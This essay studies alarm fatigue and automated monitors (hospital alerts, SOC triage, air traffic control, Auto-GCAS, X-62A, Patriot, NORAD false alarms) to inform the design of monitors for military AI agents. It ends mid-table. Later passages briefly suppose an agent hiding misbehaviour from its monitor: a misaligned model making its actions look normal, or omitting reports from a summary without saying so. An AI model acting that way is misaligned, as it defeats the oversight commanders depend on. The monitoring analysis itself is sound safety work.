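Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. A count of these overrides includes both justified and harmful ones. A doctor may have information the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may override a correct warning and harm the patient.

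*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software issued about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

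About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, and 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance, though an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was.

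These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not establish that adding reminders makes a given doctor accept fewer. Overriding reminders may well cause the repeats. A flu vaccination reminder is no longer needed once the patient has had the vaccine, but it may reappear at the next visit if the doctor overrides it, so a doctor who overrides many reminders would get many repeats.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians gradually stop noticing a reminder. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, possibly because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. The evidence for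 simple habituation is therefore mixed.

These findings do not separate justified overrides from harmful ones, because Ancker and colleagues could not individually review more than a million alerts. They describe a smaller study in which experts read patients' charts and identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction warnings. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant warnings displayed at the same time. This kind of finding is closer to what a commander would want to know than any override rate. A command could copy the method by having someone who knows the orders review a random sample of overrides each month.

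Ancker and colleagues recommend trying to suppress repeated alerts, but clinicians who had overridden a reminder once still accepted about 12 percent of its later repeats. If a monitor reused the duty officer's first answer for every similar query, the officer would have no chance to reconsider, and one mistaken override would permanently silence the alarm for those queries.

Low fatigue can also be a sign of poor alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician told interviewers that the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them and therefore felt no fatigue.

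### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts in a security operations centre check alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed such analysts about the quality of their alarms. The figure in the title reflects the analysts' impressions, not a measured error rate.

The analysts called an alarm a false positive in two situations. Sometimes the tool was wrong about what had happened. More often, it had correctly detected an activity that was legitimate in that organisation, such as an administrator doing maintenance. Alahmadi and colleagues call this legitimate activity a benign trigger. Both are false alarms by the definition given earlier. A better detector reduces the tool's mistakes, but benign triggers will continue until the tool has information about who is allowed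 to do what.

If the commander approved the informant query aloud, the duty officer's alarm had a benign trigger. Alahmadi and colleagues want tools to produce alarms that analysts can interpret, and they expect such alarms to reduce burnout and speed up the response.

Analysts may find it hard to supply the missing knowledge. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 staff real alarms from their own centre and asked whether each indicated a true security problem, and why. The staff were right in 83 percent of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. Whether 83 percent is a good result depends on the mix of alarms.

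This matters for AI triage, in which a model sorts the alarms before an analyst sees them. A developer who tests such a model will probably treat the analysts' past verdicts as the right answers. If 17 percent of those verdicts are wrong, a perfect model will appear wrong 17 percent of the time, and a model trained on them may learn to dismiss the attacks that analysts dismissed. Analysts who can't explain their own verdicts will also have trouble judging the model's stated reasons. A triage model would therefore need testing on cases where somebody has independently established what happened, such as staged attacks.

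### Air traffic control, where the cry-wolf effect hardly appeared

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Their software projects each aircraft's path and raises a conflict alert when two are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47 percent were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, nor did they have more aircraft coming too close. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people less responsive to true ones, appeared to be absent.

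This is the best evidence from real work that people can tolerate many false alarms, but it conflicts with the laboratory results less than it seems to. Just over half of the alerts were true, and people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues also responded promptly at that level. Five facilities is also a small sample for such a comparison. The result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a monitor whose alarms are true 0.09 percent of the time.

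In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched voice recordings to 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. For aircraft on long-distance routes, controllers made no response to 62 percent of the conflict alerts and 91 percent of the altitude warnings. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as aircraft getting too close. There were also no errors in a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500.

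Two-thirds of the aircraft that received a response from controllers to a conflict received it before the alert. Controllers constantly watch the traffic for conflicts, so they usually know about a conflict before the alert sounds. They also know what the aircraft are supposed to do, because they gave many of the instructions. About half of the aircraft in the long-distance conflict alerts were on special flights, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with manoeuvres arranged in advance.

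Controllers also had time to respond and an easy way to do it. When their first instruction to change course came after the alert, it typically followed by almost 90 seconds. More than 90 percent of the aircraft that got any response to a conflict received a spoken advisory about the other aircraft, while only about a third received an instruction. An advisory takes a few seconds of radio time and does not change the flight path.

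A nurse outside the room has much less to go on. In Bonafide's hospital, the message on the nurse's phone gave the room number and the word "monitor". The duty officer also has little to go on, because an AI agent works too fast for anyone to follow and the alarm may be the first sign that it has opened the informant database. If the agent had to show its plan before starting, the officer might at least expect the database query, as a controller expects an aircraft to turn.

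Despite these results, Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers. They estimated that between 81 and 87 percent of conflict alerts were unnecessary, including those that came after the controller had acted. Because their own sample contained no errors, they based the warning on research in other fields and on accidents in which controllers seem not to have responded to an alert.

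A far larger share of alerts can be false than in Wickens's data without obvious damage. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in an area of West African airspace and found that 313 were false. In 229 cases, the software had mistaken one aircraft for two because the aircraft's radar and satellite-based positions disagreed. No incident followed any of the alerts. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73 percent said they analysed the alerts before acknowledging them, and 27 percent said they simply suppressed them.

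These answers are self-reports, but they suggest that most controllers kept checking alarms even though fewer than 1 in 100 were true. This was probably because there was only about one alert a day, and controllers had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts early. Checking one alarm a day is easy even if it is nearly always false. The monitor in the worked example raises 10,000, so its volume may be a more urgent problem than its precision.

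### Trials that cut the number of alarms

Some organisations deal with the volume of alarms by switching them off, though trials have tested less drastic remedies. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, reports that some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms because earlier ones had worn out the nurses. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects.

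Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce hospital alarms, only two of which were proper experiments. In one, researchers lowered the blood oxygen alarm limit from the usual 90 percent to 85 percent for some patients recovering from surgery. This cut alarms by 61 percent, but those patients also had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen, perhaps because nurses intervened later.

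The researchers also calculated that keeping the limit at 90 percent and making the monitor wait 15 seconds before sounding would have reduced alarms by a similar amount. However, the monitor would have taken longer to detect sudden, severe drops. Delays work because most of these alarms are brief. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less.

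Most of the other trials changed several things at once, including alarm limits, delays, electrodes and which alarms made a sound. Several reduced alarms without any sign of harm, and one reported fewer emergency rescues, though that hospital had also begun monitoring every patient in a high-risk group. Each trial took place in a single hospital, where emergencies are rare, so a few months without a missed emergency is weak evidence of safety.

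It is unclear whether people respond better once there are fewer alarms. Paine and colleagues reviewed whether the remedies reduced alarms, not whether nurses then came faster. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of drug warnings before it retired irrelevant ones, and 86 percent afterwards. The pharmacists may have paid more attention, but removing warnings they always overrode could also have lowered the rate. If they had been overriding 93 of every 100 warnings and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86 percent, without reading any of them more carefully.

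Training staff may help a little even if no alarms are removed. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses dealt effectively with 39 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 47 percent afterwards. With the manual, they still silenced, ignored or delayed answering more than half.

Some hospital remedies suit AI monitors better than others. Adjusting a monitor to an agent's assignment is much like correcting alarm limits that don't fit a particular patient. Delays are less useful, because low oxygen persists until somebody treats it, while a database query is over in an instant and waiting 15 seconds would only leave the duty officer less time to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues' proposal for air traffic control, that a dismissed alert should return if the danger lasts or gets worse, is more promising. Under that rule,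 the officer could dismiss the alarm about the informant query, and the monitor would raise it again if the agent began copying names into the target list.

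## Military systems that already check their own automation

Some military aircraft carry a monitor that acts by itself, whereas alarms in hospitals and control centres only prompt a person to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It has been in service with the US Air Force since late 2014. Auto-GCAS checks a human pilot, not an AI, but its designers faced a problem that designers of monitors for military AI will also face: pilots had switched off earlier ground warnings.

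### How Auto-GCAS saves an F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or fixated on something else. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

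*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The navigation equipment places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map, builds a profile of the nearby ground and compares the two. If a crash is imminent, the software rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

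Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor, flying another aircraft, shouted "recover" over the radio. A cockpit warning would not have helped either, because the student was unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin, Auto-GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

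### Why avoiding collisions ranks last

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to stay out of the way of the mission, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. According to the FAA VAIL Project, this order means in practice that the system does nothing if it can't be sure that the danger is real or that acting would make the flight safer.

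Experience with earlier ground-warning systems explains this order. They gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off. Even when the systems were on, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. Warnings have greatly reduced these crashes in aviation as a whole, but Niedober and colleagues report that a study for the US military in 2005 and 2006 found no change in the crash rate despite the addition of numerous warning systems.

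Making Auto-GCAS trigger earlier could prevent fewer crashes if it led pilots to switch the system off. The rule for responding to doubtful alarms does not account for this. It seems to justify acting early even when most interventions would be unnecessary, because a pilot's life is worth a great many needless pull-ups. The designers expected Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past. If an earlier trigger raised that to 99 percent but led one pilot in ten to switch the system off, it would prevent only about 89 percent. A needless pull-up can also be dangerous, for example if another aircraft is flying just above.

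To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. They did not object to an intervention that was forceful and late enough, but they considered it a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

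Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because the danger at a given height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. In 1.5 seconds, a jet diving at 600 feet per second loses 900 feet, while one descending at 100 feet per second loses 150. A fixed-height warning that came just in time for the first pilot would come early enough to annoy the second.

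The 1.5-second limit also ruled out a warning. Earlier research had found that even a fully aware pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react and consistently begin a proper recovery. Warning the pilot that early would be unacceptable, and delaying the warning would leave too little time to respond. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system could be free of nuisances, so the aircraft had to make the recovery itself. The software still has to allow for errors in its map, sensors and prediction of the pull-up, and all those allowances have to fit into the 1.5 seconds.

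The same comparison would be useful for the duty officer's monitor. If an officer needs two minutes to judge an alarm but the agent sends its document 20 seconds after opening the informant database, a warning at the time of the query comes too late. The monitor must either hold the document automatically or raise the alarm earlier, such as when the agent presents its plan.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one set of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The tests provided a lot of evidence about whether the manoeuvre works, but little about needless interventions in ordinary flying. Even if none had occurred in those 141 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one every 47 hours, by the rule of three. Only long service on hundreds of aircraft could show that needless interventions were rare.

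### What pilots thought of it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with Auto-GCAS experience for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the familiar manoeuvre and a display that let them see an intervention coming. Once they no longer feared interference, they became much more willing to accept it.

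Researchers on the same project asked the pilots to graph their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the 11 who completed the graph tended to start out trusting the system too little. With experience, their trust rose to slightly below the level they thought it deserved. Nearly two-thirds of the pilots were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then reports what it did, even though their profession values being in control. The pilots with the least exposure to the system accepted the least automation.

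These users had helped develop Auto-GCAS, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them too positive. The pilots also tended to recommend the system for their colleagues without mentioning any need for it themselves. Some people in the Air Force believed that the crashes it was meant to prevent weeded out weak pilots. Crashes of aircraft without the system led to rumours that it did not work. A monitor can thus lose people's trust because of failures that were not its own, which is a reason to publish a clear record of what it did and did not do.

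For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later interviewed F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons during the first year of a field study. Researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Ho and colleagues found that the pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved increased their trust, and they attributed faults to hardware problems. In a separate online survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12 percent had experienced an activation, so most pilots' trust must have come from training, other people's stories and the absence of needless pull-ups.

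The test pilots disagreed about the display, which shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the system takes over. Supporters said this gave pilots a chance to pull up before the system did. Others worried that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how low they could fly. The field study also found that the display might change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would change pilots' behaviour, and one already felt more comfortable flying low.

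An effective monitor can lead people to take more of the risks it guards against. A commander who trusts the monitor on an AI agent may give the agent wider access or a more delicate task, just as a pilot who trusts a ground-collision warning system might fly closer to a hillside. If so, a monitor may perform better in a trial than it does later, when people have got used to its protection.

### Counting the lives saved

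Published counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's count is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The F-22 has a version that works differently, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. In April 2026 the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the system on F-16s, according to Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

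The number of F-22 saves is disputed. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 incident a definite save. Investigators must decide whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up in time.

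A count of saves also leaves out needless interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. It is still much better evidence than most AI monitors will have, because nobody can say with similar confidence what would have happened if the duty officer had let the agent continue.

### An AI pilot inside fixed limits

The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, applies a similar idea to AI. In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting machine-learning programs fly it, and in September 2023 one of them took part in a mock dogfight against a human pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation publication, a safety system that dates from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system performs what the engineers call a safety trip: it disconnects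 the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

The test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that a safety trip can be disconcerting because at first things still seem to be getting worse. But he said the trips protect the aircraft very well, and that every test flight had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The school had given the jet new computers to run the AI but left the safety trips unchanged. Engineers had designed and proven the trips decades earlier for quite different experiments, so the monitor remained independent of the AI.

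The safety pilot can also disconnect the AI with a switch. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the pilots never had to use it during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reported that when the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. These statements are about people taking over and don't give the number of automatic safety trips, so they don't show how often the AI reached a limit or how many trips were needless.

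The limits also cover only part of what could go wrong. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in the first flights, which used simulated weapons, but it did report some differences from simulation. Those differences are a good reason to have a monitor that makes no assumptions about how the AI reaches its decisions. However, an AI could aim at a friendly aircraft while keeping its speed, height and turns within every limit, and a monitor of flight limits would not intervene.

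### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had to identify targets. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them as aircraft or particular types of missile, mostly by how they fly. Depending on the mode, either the crew gives the order to fire or the system fires unless someone stops it. The crew was in effect the runtime monitor of Patriot's software.

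On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought they were defending themselves. The next day an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's equipment indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

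The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained on general threats, not on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

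The crew had few other ways to check. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that replies to a coded radio signal, but the Tornado sent no valid reply, probably because of a power failure. Missiles don't carry this equipment, so the lack of a reply couldn't help the crew tell the aircraft from a missile. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's picture of the surrounding airspace.

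A crew may have only seconds to respond to a supposed ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes how White died. After the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case the threat was real. But the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as they were ready. Standby had kept the software from firing the missiles, and people ended it without realising that the battery would then fire without any further human decision.

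The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, engaging nine successfully. But the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and Patriot units lacked a good shared picture of the airspace. The board also found Patriot's operation too automatic for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require different software, displays and training.

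The board's numbers are another example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while some 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace, so a Patriot could have misidentified a friendly aircraft on potentially millions of occasions. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Yet those two made up nearly a fifth of the 11 targets hit, the other nine being missiles.

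### Why crews trusted Patriot too much

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for many years when the Army asked for an explanation of the shootdowns. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) blames both the system's developers and the Army. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what the crew would still have to do. Soldiers who had once controlled engagements now supervised a machine that did so, and people are bad at watching an automatic process for hours when it rarely goes wrong.

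The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Patriot had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts later disputed how many missiles it had stopped. Training consisted largely of drills with standard responses, which rewarded speed and gave soldiers little practice at questioning a classification. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody has to press a button.

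Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had revealed the misclassifications, but that neither software changes nor training had properly dealt with the problem. What the testers had learned did not reach the crews who needed it. A crew that knew how Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile might at least have asked whether that was happening.

This looks like the automation bias seen in the aircraft-identification experiments, but the crews' trust was not simply a personal failing. An individual soldier could not practically have learned that the software was wrong about friendly aircraft, and the Army's training encouraged the opposite belief. Waiting was also dangerous, since an anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew. Hawley therefore doubts that putting a person in charge of the decision is enough without much deeper training. More control would not have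 helped the Tornado's crew much if the soldiers had still had only a minute to decide, no radio reply and a screen showing an incoming missile.

### Physical limits and judgements about intent

Auto-GCAS and the X-62A's safety trips compare measured quantities with limits set by the aircraft's strength, its ability to manoeuvre and the terrain. Their designers can test those limits in advance. The Patriot crew had to judge what an object was from a label the software had inferred, without good independent evidence and under threat of attack. Automation worked better in the aircraft systems mainly because their task was easier, so the success of Auto-GCAS is not a good argument for automating judgements like the Patriot crew's.

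A monitor that checks whether a drone has left its permitted area, or whether an agent has opened a forbidden database, resembles Auto-GCAS. If the limit is clear and the measurement is reliable, the monitor can act immediately, without human approval. A monitor for an AI agent's intentions is much more like Patriot. It infers a hidden property from outward behaviour and gives a busy person a label, such as "possible misuse of informant data", that the person can't easily verify. An officer who reviews suggestions from today's AI targeting tools may face much the same problem.

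In some respects, an agent's intent is even harder to judge than Patriot's tracks. The Tornado was certainly an aircraft, and a working transponder could have identified it as friendly, but there may be no comparable record of why an agent made a query. An enemy who plants instructions will also try to make the agent's actions look normal, and a misaligned model might do the same, whereas terrain involves no such deception.

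Auto-GCAS also has a response that is nearly always safe. Pulling up delays the pilot by a few seconds, and the flight then continues. Halting an AI agent in combat may not be safe, so the designer of an AI monitor has to find a response that is both quick and easy to reverse before copying Auto-GCAS's automatic takeover.

Sometimes a designer can have the monitor enforce a limit instead of inferring the agent's intent. For the informant query, the monitor could let the agent read the database, whatever its reason, but automatically hold any document that contains an informant's name until the commander approves its release. Like Auto-GCAS, it would wait to intervene until the last point before the harm becomes hard to undo. If the agent used the names only to check its sources, nobody would have to answer an alarm and the search for the launcher would continue.

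This approach requires a list of the names and control over every route by which a document can leave. It could still miss a description that identifies an informant without naming anyone. Some misbehaviour has no such boundary. If the agent leaves doubtful reports out of its summary without saying so, every query and document may be within the rules, so someone has to compare the summary with the reports. A command could prepare officers for that work by showing them known examples of the system's mistakes, mixed with cases in which it was right, and having them practise telling the two apart. The Patriot crews' training largely failed to do this.

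## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Several times in 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD showed Soviet missiles that did not exist. The officers watching for a nuclear attack on North America could check these warnings because some sensors sent data to them directly instead of through a central computer. They also had a few more minutes than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had about a minute to judge the software's label and no good way to check it.

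### Two kinds of sensor and four command posts

Two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated the alarms in the summer of 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Something that triggers a false detection in one kind of sensor will usually not trigger one in the other. For example, a hot spot on the ground can look like a launch to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

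Four command posts monitored the warning data. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, had one in Nebraska. The other two were in the Pentagon and at an alternate site in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which looked for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. Most other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other posts. Those posts could therefore check a NORAD report of a submarine attack against both satellite and radar data, but could check a report of land-based missiles only against satellite data.

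When anything ambiguous appeared, the command posts held a conference at one of three levels. A missile display conference involved only the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

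### Eighteen months of conferences

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 to the end of June 1980.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posts held nearly seven routine conferences a day and met over a possible threat about once every four days. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. Every alarm in a period without an attack is false, so this alone does not show that the system was badly adjusted. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Some routine conferences took place only because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor. In *False Missile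 Alerts*, the defence secretary, Harold Brown (1980), told President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union also made about 50 to 60 test launches a year. The direction of flight usually showed that a test was harmless.

The levels let duty officers handle thousands of events among themselves, and senior officers had to join only four times. Two of those four alarms came from NORAD's computers, and the other two began with real objects.

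On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the emergency call at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar had predicted, with high confidence, an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to bring Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into a further emergency call. The officer considered doing so but waited, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to have four or five minutes left and no clear idea how to use them. The officer was right to wait, but broke the rules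 by doing so. If the second radar had been out of order during a real attack, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning.

On the night of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of a training exercise. The computer's range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, until the missiles came down in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the emergency aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had begun to roll. Security analysts would call this launch a benign trigger, because the sensors had correctly detected something harmless.

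### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live system, and the computers automatically sent the warning to the other command posts, as they would a real one.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed Brzezinski a memorandum in which Brown explained the incident to Carter. The staff at NORAD could not tell at once that the data were false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors' direct reports did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites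 had detected no launches. The conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

NORAD meanwhile launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to state that no attack was under way. The two figures may differ only because the officers reached that conclusion before NORAD formally stated it.

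Accounts also conflict on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had some reason to play the incident down, but misleading the president about this would have been risky because hundreds of airmen would have known the truth, so his account seems more likely.

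Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, also attributed the failure to a test tape. But NORAD spent four months trying to repeat the failure and could not. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether the cause was a human error, a computer error or both. Brown's written explanation did not satisfy the White House. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of government documents, Brzezinski's deputy called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter wrote on it that the president should have been told of such a serious mistake immediately.

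Brown also told Carter that the possibility of recurrence had been "eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Despite this rule, test data entered the live system as real data twice in two days less than four months later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Neither event caused a military reaction. Before the second test, NORAD had given all the participants at least 72 hours' notice and connected them by telephone, so they recognised the error at once.

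### A chip that wrote 2s

The three alarms of May and June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the small computer that prepared them for transmission began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong.

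The first of these alarms, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter dated 7 June, reports that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Nobody took any action except to begin a technical investigation.

Hart and Goldwater report that the second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The times below come mostly from Brown's memorandum.

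| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
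| 32 | A threat assessment conference, called in the meantime, ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

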